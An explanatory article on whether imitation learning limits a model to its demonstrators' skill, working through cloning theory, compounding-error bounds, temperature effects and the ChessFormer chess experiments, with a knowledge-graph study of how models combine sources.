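# Whether imitation learning limits a game-playing model to the level of its human demonstrators

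## What imitation learning is, and why it might set a ceiling

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else performing it. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a developer trains a model to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The method dates from the late 1980s, when ALVINN, an early self-driving system, used it to map camera input directly to control commands. In games, the demonstrators are the players whose archived games the model is trained on. The trained model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible move in each position. Researchers tend to call any demonstrator an "expert", regardless of skill.

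Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system by trial and error on a reward such as winning. A behavioural clone gets no such reward, so one might expect it to play no better than the people it copies. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, describes this as a common point of confusion. It says the system is by design "not in general intended to outperform the expert", because its purpose is to replicate behaviour rather than discover better strategies. The survey allows exceptions, all of which add some mechanism to plain copying. One method trains a clone, then trains a new one that gives more weight to the actions to which the first assigned high probability, on the theory that unlikely actions are more often mistakes. Another family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the demonstrator's goal and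 then optimises for it directly.

The survey describes the purpose of imitation learning, but that doesn't establish a limit on what the method can do. Whether a limit exists depends on how the model picks its moves and on what "better than the demonstrators" means.

### From game records to move probabilities

A game archive can be split into pairs, each made up of a position and the move a human chose there. The model receives the position, either as a board or as the list of moves so far, and outputs a probability for every candidate move. Training adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss. For each recorded move, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that move, and training minimizes the average over the archive. The loss is 0.69 for a move given probability 0.5 and 4.61 for a move given probability 0.01.

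Suppose that 1,000 games in the archive pass through the same position, and that the players chose move A in 500 of them, move B in 300 and move C in 200. A model that outputs probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for these moves has an average loss of 1.03, while one that outputs 80%, 10% and 10% has an average loss of 1.26. The first set of probabilities gives the lowest possible loss, so a perfectly trained model outputs it. The loss doesn't depend on how good the moves are, so B gets 30% even if it is the only winning move.

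To play a game, the model picks each move from these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how. At temperature 1, it plays A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Lower temperatures raise each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescale the results to sum to 1, which favors the likelier moves. At 0.5, the model plays A 66% of the time, B 24% and C 11%, and near 0 it almost always plays A. Changing the temperature affects only how the model chooses moves, not how it was trained.

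### What a rating measures

Most claims about a model outplaying its demonstrators rest on ratings. A rating system gives each player a number and adjusts it after every game, so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result between them. In the Elo system the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated 1700 against one rated 1500 the exponent is −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, which gives an expected score of 1/1.316, or 0.76. Course notes from the University at Buffalo use this same 200-point step as a unit of skill, since it predicts the same score for beginners as for champions.

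After the game, A's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If K is 20, a 1700 player who loses to a 1500 player drops about 15 points. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, calls the model simplistic and restrictive, especially in how it handles draws, but finds its approximations reasonable. A post on Lichess, a free online chess server, points out that the formula ignores who plays white and assumes that all players are equally consistent.

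The most important limitation here is that a rating describes a player relative to a pool of opponents. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and starts everyone at 1500. It cautions that ratings from different servers cannot be compared, and that its own are often higher than those of Chess.com or FIDE, the international federation. Ratings are also separate for different time controls, so the same person may have one rating for three-minute games and a quite different one for half-hour games. If a clone earns 1500 against computer engines at one speed, and its demonstrators earned 1300 against each other at another, the 200-point gap may reflect a difference in skill or a difference between the pools.

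### Three ceilings

"No better than its demonstrators" can mean at least three things. Suppose three players each face four positions. Each position has one right move, worth one point, and the table gives each player's probability of finding it.

| Player | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
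| Cal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The pool average is the mean of the three totals, 1.0 points. The best demonstrator is Ann, with 1.5 points. The support limit is the highest score possible using only moves that at least one player has a nonzero probability of making. Here it is 3 points out of a possible 4, because at least one player sometimes finds the right move in each of the first three positions, but nobody ever finds it in the fourth.

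A model that scores 1.3 does better than its average demonstrator but worse than its best one. A model that scores 2.5 does better than all of them, using only moves that they also used.

In a large archive, the support limit is so high that it rules out little. Among a million beginners, somebody will have played almost every legal move in any common position, including the right one. But a model trained on that archive can still fall far short of the limit. If it gives the right move a probability of 0.3 in every position and samples at temperature 1, it will play 40 right moves in a row about once in 10^21 games.

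### The averaging argument

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of one of these ceilings in Proposition 1. The title refers to any case in which a model scores higher than the best demonstrator in its data.

Let there be k players with policies f_1 to f_k. Each training position gets its move from one of them, whom the set-up picks uniformly at random. The moves in the data then follow the mixture

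f_mix(move | position) = (1/k) × [f_1(move | position) + … + f_k(move | position)]

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, as with moves A, B and C above. If the learner has unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, the trained model is therefore f_mix.

Next, attach a reward to every move in every position, for instance the chance of winning after it. A policy's expected reward in a position is the sum of these rewards, each weighted by the probability of the move. This makes expected reward linear in the policy: a mixture of policies in equal parts earns the equal-parts average of what they earn separately. Averaging over the positions in the test gives

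R(model) = (1/k) × [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ the largest of R(f_1), …, R(f_k)

because an average cannot exceed its largest member.

The proof in fact shows that the model's score equals the pool average, 1.0 in the table, so the model matches the best demonstrator only if all the demonstrators are equally good. This result does not depend on the support limit. "Average" here means average score, which can differ a good deal from average rating. For example, a model that plays half its games like a 2000-rated player and half like a 1000-rated player scores about 0.25 on average against opponents rated 2000. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated about 1810, which is well above the mean rating of 1500 but still below 2000.

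Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion rests on the simplifying assumption that every player is equally likely to supply the move in every position. They grant that an unequal weighting might outperform the best demonstrator. In the table, for example, a model that played Ann's move in position 1, Ben's in position 2 and Cal's in position 3 would have an expected score of 1.9 points, compared with Ann's 1.5.

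The proof also requires sampling at temperature 1. At low temperature the model plays the pool's favourite move, whose reward can be higher than any single player's average, and the linear step fails. (Their formula for temperature puts the probabilities themselves in the exponent where the usual one has their logarithms. It does not return the model's own distribution at temperature 1, but both versions end at the favourite move as the temperature approaches 0.)

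There must also be no conditioning, which means giving the model information, such as a rating, a result or an instruction, that changes which kind of player it predicts. A model conditioned on being Ann would score 1.5, which is above the pool average but only equal to the best demonstrator's score.

The proof also assumes that the test positions are fixed, but in a real game each move affects which positions come next. Suppose a win takes two correct moves in a row, and one player always finds the first but never the second, while another always finds the second but never the first. Neither player ever wins, but a model that imitates one of the two at random on each move wins a quarter of its games. The same method can also do worse than the players it copies. If two players win every game by following different plans, and mixing the plans loses, a model that picks a plan at random again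 halfway through loses half its games.

A model that is given the whole list of moves, and predicts it perfectly, avoids both effects. If it opens like one player, it continues like that player, so each of its games is in effect played by one demonstrator. Its average result is then the pool average again, if the archive pairs players with opponents at random. Human archives mostly pair players of similar strength, so even this version holds only roughly in practice.

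### Why a clone may fall below its demonstrators

The argument so far assumes a perfect imitator. A real model has finite data and capacity, and one error can lead to more. Suppose a chess model trained by imitation leaves its queen on a square where no demonstrator would have left it. The training data contains few positions like the next one, so the model's predictions are worse there and another error becomes more likely. Researchers call the mismatch between the training positions and those the model reaches in its own play covariate shift, and they call the resulting buildup of errors compounding error.

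Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Let a game last T moves, let each move cost something between 0 and 1, and let ε be the rate at which the clone departs from the demonstrator's choice in positions that the demonstrator reaches. Then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

In a game of T moves, a clone with error rate ε has at most a Tε chance of departing from the demonstrator's play at least once. After a departure, the clone may in the worst case incur the full cost on every move, which adds at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε. With 40 moves and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 16 out of a possible 40, whereas isolated errors would have added 0.4.

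Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to tasks where quadratic growth does occur, so it is not just an artefact of a pessimistic proof. In one, due to Kääriäinen, the model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it has to use its own previous output. For 40 steps and a 1% error rate, the paper's formula gives 6.4 expected mistakes.

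The remedy, DAgger, lets the clone play, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each position the clone reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The gap between the clone's performance and the demonstrator's then grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single departure can add to the gap if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. In a racing game, one of DAgger's test beds, a driver can often steer back onto the track, so u stays small. It is larger in chess, where a demonstrator who takes over after the clone has lost its queen often cannot recover. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can be consulted during training, so most game-playing clones, which learn from archives of past games, are left with the plain method.

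For over a decade the usual reading was that cloning suits long tasks badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, changed that picture for clones that train on cross-entropy, which they call the logarithmic loss. They assume that the total reward for a game lies between 0 and some R, and that the model is able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. If the demonstrator always plays the same move in the same position, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected shortfall is at most

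8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded games and N the number of policies that the model could represent. The length of the game appears nowhere. Chess fits the condition on reward well, since a game yields one result and R is 1. With a million games and a logarithm of 1,000, the shortfall is at most 0.008 points per game, whether games last 20 moves or 200. (N does grow with length if the model learns a separate policy for every move number, but modern networks use the same parameters throughout.)

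The improvement comes from counting games in which the clone departs from the demonstrator, rather than individual moves as the older proof did. Minimising cross-entropy over an archive amounts to fitting the probability of entire games, which directly limits the share of games containing any departure. A departure lowers a game's score by at most R, however many moves follow it. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as the task grew longer.

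The guarantee is weaker when demonstrators don't always play the same move in the same position, as with a pool of human players. The shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of games, but it still doesn't depend on game length as long as the total reward stays bounded. If rewards instead accumulate with each move, Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic dependence on game length is unavoidable for such demonstrators.

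The older bound still holds. *Projected Distillation* (2026) remarks that the bound's quadratic term scales with the fit error, so a learner that imitates perfectly suffers no compounding. Later work has changed the view of when fit error does harm, and much of the suspicion now falls on models that cannot represent their demonstrator. For example, a chess clone that sees the board but not the clock cannot represent how a human plays differently with ten seconds left than with ten minutes.

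Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that errors can then compound again. Cross-entropy training can settle on a policy whose error grows in proportion to the length of the game, even if the model could represent another policy that stays close to the demonstrator throughout. They also prove that no objective that adds up losses move by move can avoid this in the worst case. In experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the performance of clones that learned to control simulated bodies from partial observations also depended strongly on the length of the task. The paper concludes that this kind of mismatch, more than a shortage of data, may be the main reason clones do worse on long tasks.

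Compounding also affects whether a clone could outplay its demonstrator by avoiding the demonstrator's slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a player who has a fixed probability on each move of making a random slip instead of the intended move. They ask how many recorded games a learner needs to match the player without the slips. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the length of the game once the player averages more than roughly one slip per game, even if the learner knows the slip rate. With 40 moves and a slip rate of 10%, only about 1.5% of games contain no slip, so few recorded games show how play without slips continues late in a game.

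Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature removes random slips, but their proof assumes a learner with unlimited data in every position. With limited data, slips multiply the number of games needed by about (1 − η)^−(T+2), where η is the slip rate and T is the number of moves. For 40 moves, that factor is about 84 at a slip rate of 10%. The Lichess archive from which they drew their training games holds about a billion games, which is probably enough. At a slip rate of 50%, the factor exceeds four trillion.

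## ChessFormer: a chess model trained only on weak players

The averaging argument fails at low temperature, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone can then beat every player in its data. To test this, they trained three chess models, all named ChessFormer, on games between players below a fixed rating. Two of the three played much better than the best players in their training data.

### What low temperature changes

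With f_1 to f_k for the players' policies and R for expected reward, as before, and f̂ for the policy of the model as it plays, transcendence means that

R(f̂) > the largest of R(f_1), …, R(f_k)

The ceiling here is the level of the best demonstrator. The definition assumes the idealised learner from the averaging argument. It also assumes that every position can appear in the training data and that no position has the same reward for all moves.

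Let f_max be the policy that always plays the model's most likely move, choosing evenly among ties. By Proposition 2, f_max beats the best demonstrator if and only if the model also does so at some temperature below 1 and at every lower temperature. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of each move approaches its probability under f_max. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it approaches the reward of f_max. If f_max beats the best demonstrator, the model must therefore do so too once the temperature is low enough. The converse holds because the model is f_max at temperature 0.

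The closer the top two moves are in popularity, the lower the temperature has to be for the model to choose the more popular one reliably. If 40% of the pool plays one move and 39% plays another, at temperature 0.1 the model chooses the first only 1.3 times as often as the second. At temperature 0.001, it chooses the first about 100 billion times as often.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature play as a majority vote among the demonstrators. It is closer to a pooling of probabilities, since the model can choose a move that is no demonstrator's favourite. In their toy example, two players usually choose different bad moves but sometimes choose the same good one. If, for instance, each plays the good move 40% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, averaging gives the good move 40% and each bad move 30%. The model therefore always plays the good move, even though neither player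 prefers it.

### One noisy player, or several who each know a part

Whether f_max beats the best demonstrator depends on what kind of errors the demonstrators make. Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who plays the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all the moves, including the best one. With 30 possible moves and ρ = 0.9, this player chooses the best move 13% of the time (0.1 + 0.9/30) and each of the others 3% of the time. Because the best move is always the most likely, a model that imitates this player at low temperature makes no mistakes, even though the player errs on 87% of moves. The same holds for any ρ below 1. A single demonstrator provides enough variety if they make different errors on different occasions.

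Proposition 4 covers several demonstrators with complementary skills. It divides all positions into k groups, and each of k players plays perfectly in a different group and at random in the rest. In any position, one player supplies the best move and the other k − 1 choose randomly. With ten players and 30 moves, the best move again has a probability of 13% and the others have 3% each, and low temperature again yields perfect play. If the test includes positions from at least two groups, every player plays at random in some of them, so the model outperforms them all.

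Both results depend on errors being spread over enough different wrong moves that none becomes more common than the right one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), which calls this mechanism "skill denoising", gives the condition as uncorrelated errors, which is stricter than necessary because errors can overlap to some extent.

### Scattered errors and shared traps

Suppose a player's queen is under attack. In the training data, 40% of players find the one good retreat, which gives them a 60% chance of winning. The rest choose among six other moves, 10% picking each, and each of these moves gives them a 30% chance.

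In another position, the opponent offers a poisoned pawn, and 55% of players take it. They lose a piece and are left with a 10% chance of winning. Another 35% find the right reply and have a 60% chance. The remaining 10% split evenly between two harmless moves, each of which gives a 30% chance.

The table gives the model's average chance of winning after its move.

| Temperature | Queen under attack | Poisoned pawn |
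|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 51.8% | 24.5% |
| Near 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% |

If the best player in the pool finds the queen's retreat 70% of the time, that player averages 51%. The model scores below this at temperature 1, slightly above it at 0.5 and well above it near 0. With the poisoned pawn, lowering the temperature drops the model from the pool average to far below it, because the model now takes the pawn every time. Going from temperature 1 to near 0 gains 18 points in the queen position and loses 19.5 in the pawn position, so it raises the overall score only if scattered errors come up more often than shared traps.

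In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern, that a chess model trained on many players' games at once may suppress rare but effective moves. They trained separate networks on the games of individual grandmasters and combined five of them with a router that selects which two to use as the game proceeds. As a control, they trained networks of the same size on the same pool of games, but divided the games among the five networks at random. Every model always played its most likely move, the equivalent of zero temperature, yet the version that kept the players separate scored higher against the chess engine Stockfish. So at least among grandmasters, pooling players' games appears to lose some playing strength that low temperature doesn't restore.

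### Training and rating the models

Zhang and colleagues built the ChessFormer models as transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, with 50 million parameters each. They drew on about a billion games in the Lichess archive for January to October 2023. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. These are only upper limits, so the games used for ChessFormer 1500 also include those of much weaker players. Training took 100,000 steps of 125,000 characters each, enough text for roughly 30 million games.

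The models read and write games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. They receive no board, rules or player ratings. This makes the task harder, and also means that temperature acts on characters rather than whole moves. Suppose a model assigns 30% probability to its only plausible queen move, written Qd4, 20%, 15% and 10% to three knight moves, which start with N, and the remaining 25% to various pawn moves. The most likely first character is N, with 45%, so near temperature 0 the model plays the 20% knight move even though the queen move is more likely. ChessFormer therefore only approximates the policy f_max in the proofs.

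The proofs also assume that every demonstrator has a policy for every position. This is a bigger gap between the theory and the experiment, because most positions in the archive are unique after about move 15. In those positions, the model can't combine different players' moves and has to extrapolate from similar positions. To show that it can do this, Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal representations of games and found that it separates decided positions from undecided ones and groups similar openings together. This is only indirect evidence that the model can pool players' judgments in new positions, so the ratings are the more important test.

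The ratings come from games against Stockfish. To place Stockfish on the same scale as human players, Zhang and colleagues had three of its levels play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, which imitate humans of particular ratings. Level 1 was rated 1552, level 3 was rated 1842 and level 5 was rated 2142, each uncertain by about 50 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, so each model's rating is based on 300 games. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At temperature 0.001, the five attempts are almost always the same move, so if anything this rule puts the low-temperature models at a disadvantage.

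Stockfish's developers use a different calibration, which puts level 1 at an estimated 1468 and level 5 at 2204, according to Frisoni and colleagues, who caution that these figures depend on the hardware, the version and the time control. A model that roughly matches level 1 would be rated about 80 points lower on this calibration. The Lichess calibration is still the better choice here because the cut-offs of 1000, 1300 and 1500 are Lichess ratings.

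### Results

At temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. They exceeded their cut-offs only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cut-off at any temperature Zhang and colleagues tried, and its best rating was similar to those of the players in its data. Since most of these players are rated below 1500, the model was probably still stronger than the average player in its data, but not stronger than the best one.

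The result for ChessFormer 1000 is far too large to be noise. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 should score about 5 points in the 300 games against Stockfish, while a player rated 1450 should score about 47. Some players rated just under 1000 are improving quickly and are stronger than their ratings, so the rating cut-off is an imperfect measure of the best demonstrator's strength, but this would have to account for a gap of about 450 rating points. The margin for ChessFormer 1300 is smaller, at 150 to 200 rating points, and depends more on the calibration. The test is also weak evidence of how the three models rank against each other, because a player rated 1500 should score only about 10 points more than one rated 1450.

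To find out where the improvement comes from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. In every position where it was the model's turn, they sampled 100 moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

| Temperature | Mean chance of winning after the move | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
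|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 produces a mean gain of 2.15 percentage points per move, with a margin of 0.17. The temperature makes little difference in most positions but a large difference in a few. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves until they make a serious blunder. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a queen can capture either a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next move. As the temperature falls, the model settles on taking a pawn with check instead. Most players in the training pool evidently avoid both losing captures.

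The gains can't be added up over a game. At 38 moves per game, they would total about 82 percentage points, more than the model's expected score against this opponent. Stockfish's evaluation assumes strong play after each move, but in these games both sides soon make further errors and lose what they gained.

Low temperature also doesn't produce play close to the perfect play of Propositions 3 and 4. Even at a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 differs from Stockfish's first choice in about 70% of positions. Some of these differences are harmless, because a position can have several good moves. But the model loses more games than it wins against an opponent rated about 1550, so many of the differing moves must be mistakes. Either the demonstrators make the same mistakes, or the network introduces them.

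Zhang and colleagues write that the result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. They describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". In the theory, every move ChessFormer plays at low temperature is one that some demonstrator plays with nonzero probability, so although it beats the best demonstrator, it stays within the much higher support limit.

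### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not improve on its players

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data for ChessFormer 1500 is not diverse enough. They argue that a 1000-rated player can be thought of as a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If so, a stronger player's remaining weaknesses are mostly gaps in understanding shared by others at the same level, which sampling at a low temperature cannot remove.

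They support this by measuring how much players disagree. For each position they compute a normalized entropy

H = −[p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_n log₂ p_n] / log₂ n

where n is the number of legal moves and p_1 to p_n are the shares of players who chose each one. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the choices are spread evenly. From a million games in each dataset, they took the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which gave between 2,681 and 3,169 positions per dataset. The average entropy was highest for the 1000 data, lower for the 1300 data and lowest for the 1500 data.

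This supports their account only weakly. Positions with more than 100 recorded moves come mainly from openings, the early middlegame and some endgames, while many decisive blunders happen in middlegame positions that occur only once. The three averages also cover different numbers of positions, so some of the difference between them may come from which positions they include.

A more basic problem is that entropy measures how much players disagree, not which of them are right. With 30 legal moves, the poisoned-pawn position above has an entropy of 0.29. If two of the shares were swapped, so that 55% of players found the right reply and 35% took the pawn, the entropy would still be 0.29. But lowering the temperature would then raise the chance of winning from 39.5% to 60%, whereas in the original position it cut the chance from 29.5% to 10%. A better test would measure how often the most popular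 move is good and how much better it is than the pool's average move.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated five demonstrators that sorted inputs into ten classes, each using a distorted copy of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But larger distortions make the demonstrators both less accurate and more varied, so the simulation doesn't show which of the two matters. In another experiment, lower temperatures improved language models' scores on a reading-comprehension test. That experiment did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from, so it did not test for transcendence.

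All three models finished at around 1450 to 1500, even though their cut-offs were up to 500 points apart. Another possible explanation, then, is that a network of this size trained on chess as text can reach only about 1500, whatever games it learns from. If so, ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 exceeded their cut-offs only because those cut-offs were below that level.

Two papers from 2026 are evidence against a fixed limit of this kind. Both use a model by Adam Karvonen, who also wrote the training code that Zhang and colleagues adapted. Karvonen's model is about the same size as ChessFormer and also reads games as text, but its Lichess data had no rating cut-off. Frisoni and colleagues used it and the three ChessFormers as starting points for their grandmaster networks. Networks that started from ChessFormer improved only slightly as the cut-off rose from 1000 to 1500, while those that started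 from Karvonen's model were much stronger. Training on grandmasters also raised the score of Karvonen's model against Stockfish's weakest level from 54.1% to between 57.8% and 65.6%, depending on the grandmaster. The largest gain was about 84 Elo points, from better games at the same network size.

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) compares ChessFormer 1500 and Karvonen's model more directly, by testing both against the 210-million-parameter base model from the CHSM8 family of chess transformers. The base model played 200 games against each, and all three models always played their most likely legal move. The base model finished 363 Elo points ahead of ChessFormer 1500 and 166 ahead of Karvonen's model, which implies that Karvonen's model is about 200 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500. The 95% intervals are wide, at 309 to 434 and 122 to 216, but they are still 93 points apart at their closest.

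A common opponent matters because ratings from different papers are hard to compare. Frisoni and colleagues reviewed how researchers estimate the strength of chess language models and found no two papers that used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. The comparison through CHSM8 still assumes that Elo differences add up across opponents, and the two models' training may have differed in more than the rating cut-off. Even so, a gap this large makes it unlikely that such networks are limited to a rating of 1500 regardless of their training data.

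It is still plausible that the network's own errors offset some of what it gains from denoising, which is a weaker version of the rival explanation. Illegal moves are the clearest example, since a human on Lichess cannot play one. Frisoni and colleagues found that when they restricted their five best grandmaster networks to legal moves, the average score rose from 64.1% to 77.1%, a gain of about 110 Elo points. Their rules were stricter than those for ChessFormer, because any illegal move lost the game immediately, but at temperature 0.001 ChessFormer's five attempts at a legal move help little more than one would.

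The two explanations may therefore both be partly right. Players rated below 1000 make many scattered errors, so the gain from removing them far outweighs the errors the network adds. Stronger players make fewer such errors, so for ChessFormer 1500 the gain and the loss may roughly cancel. Training a larger network on the same games could separate the explanations. If it rose well above 1500, the smaller network's own errors were the main obstacle, and if it didn't, the players' shared mistakes would more likely be the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained only 50-million-parameter chess models, and neither Frisoni and colleagues nor Badanin trained a larger one on the restricted data. Neither paper measured ChessFormer 1000 or 1300 against its demonstrators' ratings, so the evidence that these two models surpassed their demonstrators still comes from the original 300-game tests.

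## Simulated demonstrators who know different things

The players in ChessFormer's training data differ in the errors they make and in the positions they reach, so their games can't show which differences a model needs to beat them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Natalie Abreu and three of the researchers behind ChessFormer replaced the players with simulated sources of facts. They chose what each source gets right and how often it writes about each subject, so they could vary one cause at a time.

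The averaging argument assumes that all demonstrators supply equal shares of the data in every position. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption in their experiments, which involve no games, but it fails in games too. In a real archive, a player who always answers 1.e4 with the Sicilian Defence supplies many Sicilian positions and no French ones. If players steer towards positions they handle well, the archive contains more good play than an equal mix would. Abreu and colleagues call the resulting gain skill selection.

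### When specialists supply most of the data

Let g(i | x) be the share of the data in position x that comes from demonstrator i. A perfectly trained model at temperature 1 then plays

f_mix(move | x) = g(1 | x) × f_1(move | x) + … + g(k | x) × f_k(move | x)

This is the earlier mixture, except that the weights can now change from position to position instead of always being 1/k.

Suppose that Dora scores 0.9 in open positions and 0.3 in closed ones, that Emil does the reverse, and that the test contains equal numbers of both. Each of them averages 0.6. If each supplies half the data everywhere, the model also scores 0.6. But if Dora supplies 80% of the data on open positions and Emil 80% on closed ones, the model's score in either type is

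0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Plain imitation at temperature 1 now beats the best demonstrator. The gain depends entirely on which demonstrators supply the data for each type. If the specialist supplied only 30% of the data in each type, the model would score 0.48, below the pool average.

Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that two demonstrators, a and b, must meet for the model to beat both. With r_a(x) and r_b(x) for their expected rewards in position x, the condition is

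average over test positions of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

The proof compares the model with each demonstrator separately. The model differs from a only in the share of moves it takes from b, so its lead over a in position x is g(b | x) × [r_b(x) − r_a(x)]. Its lead over b is g(a | x) × [r_a(x) − r_b(x)]. The sum of these leads is the expression in the theorem. If the model beats both players, both leads are positive on average, and so is their sum. In the example, the model leads each player by 0.18, and the expression equals 0.36. If the shares are equal in every position, the expression is zero, so the model can't beat both players, which agrees with the averaging argument.

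The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose instead that Dora scores 0.9 everywhere, Emil scores 0.3 everywhere and Dora supplies 80% of all the data. The expression is still 0.36 and the model still scores 0.78, but it now loses to Dora. (Abreu and colleagues describe the condition as a correlation between supplying more of the data and playing better. That is a little loose, because in this case neither difference varies, so there is nothing to correlate.)

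The theorem also applies only at temperature 1. At low temperature, equal shares of the data are enough if the demonstrators' errors are scattered, and unequal shares can help if they aren't. Suppose three players have each mastered a different type of endgame. They find the right move 90% of the time in their own type and 10% of the time in the others, and whenever they miss it, they all play the same wrong move. With equal shares, the right move has a probability of 37% and the wrong move 63%, so near temperature 0 the model plays the wrong move every time. If the specialist supplies 80% of the data in each type, the right move has a probability of 74% and the model always plays it. The model switches to the right move when the specialist's share passes 50%.

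### Facts about an invented world

Abreu and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by facts, for their experiments. They took the structure of a graph built from Wikidata and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, replace the entities with fictional ones. One fact is that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. The fictional graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, none of which a language model could have learned before the experiment.

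Each source has its own copy of the graph with some facts corrupted, for instance by swapping one country for another. It writes paragraphs about randomly chosen entities, with one sentence per fact. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, on these paragraphs and then asked it to complete each true fact. The model answers at temperature 0 unless they state otherwise.

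The first experiment in this setting reproduced the denoising result. With 100 sources that each got only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. At temperature 1, however, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source. The improvement also depends on the number of sources. With only three, whose wrong answers never coincide, a vote with ties broken at random would be right only about 23% of the time.

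To study selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each source a different accuracy in each cluster. A setting called α controls how far sources keep to what they know. A source with accuracy s in a cluster writes down a fact from it with probability

αs + (1 − α)

At α = 1, a source that is right 90% of the time writes down 90% of the facts, and one that is right 5% of the time writes down 5%. At α = 0.8, they write down 92% and 24%, so the specialist's advantage shrinks from a factor of 18 to a factor of less than 4.

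The experiments used values of α from 0.8 to 1, and each source was right about either 1% or 10% of the graph. With enough sources and a high α, the model reached near-perfect accuracy in both cases, and accuracy rose consistently with α. The number of sources also sets the support limit, because ten sources that each know 1% of the facts know at most 10% between them, and the model can't learn the rest from them.

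Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-specialists share, but their experiment doesn't fully test this. As they describe the method, they corrupt each source's facts separately, so non-specialists would mostly give different wrong answers, which the model can discard at temperature 0 by denoising alone. The effect of α is still good evidence that it helps when sources write mainly about what they know, but weaker evidence that selection would overcome an error most of the pool makes, such as taking the poisoned pawn.

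### Questions that no source can answer

Selection works only if some source knows the answer. Suppose one source knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model trained on both might combine the two facts. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization". Unlike denoising and selection, it would take a model past the support limit, because no source could give the answer except by guessing.

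In this experiment each source knew one cluster and made no errors. Abreu and colleagues switched to a larger model, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, and trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-hop facts, each linking two single facts from the same source, to teach it the form of the question. The main test used about 65,000 two-hop facts that linked single facts from different sources. A further test used about 6,000 two-hop facts that the model had not seen, each linking single facts from the same source.

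| Method | Halves from different sources | Halves from one source |
|---|---|---|
| Guess an entity directly linked to the first one | 9% | 9% |
| Guess the most common answer of the right type | 20% | 15% |
| Standard training | 34% | 70% |
| Training with more varied phrasing | 37% | 79% |
| Chain of thought | 62% | 92% |

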